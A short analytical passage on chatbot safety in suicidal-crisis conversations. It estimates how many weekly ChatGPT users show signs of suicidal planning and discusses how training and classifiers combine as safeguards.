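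ChatGPT has far more users than the scripted chatbots in the failure reports. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts the number at more than one billion a week. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that share still holds, about 1.5 million people have such conversations each week. If one in 10,000 of them received a dangerous reply, there would be 150 cases a week. At the same failure rate, a chatbot with Tessa's 5,200 users would probably never produce one.

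These failures also don't show how well training works alone. Before the long-conversation statement, ChatGPT already had classifiers that could block replies, and Anthropic told Axios that it uses both specialized training and classifiers that detect a crisis and display support. A harmful reply from ChatGPT or Anthropic's app may therefore have got past a filter as well as the training. Tests through the API remove the app's controls, but a provider may run other safeguards there that outsiders cannot see.
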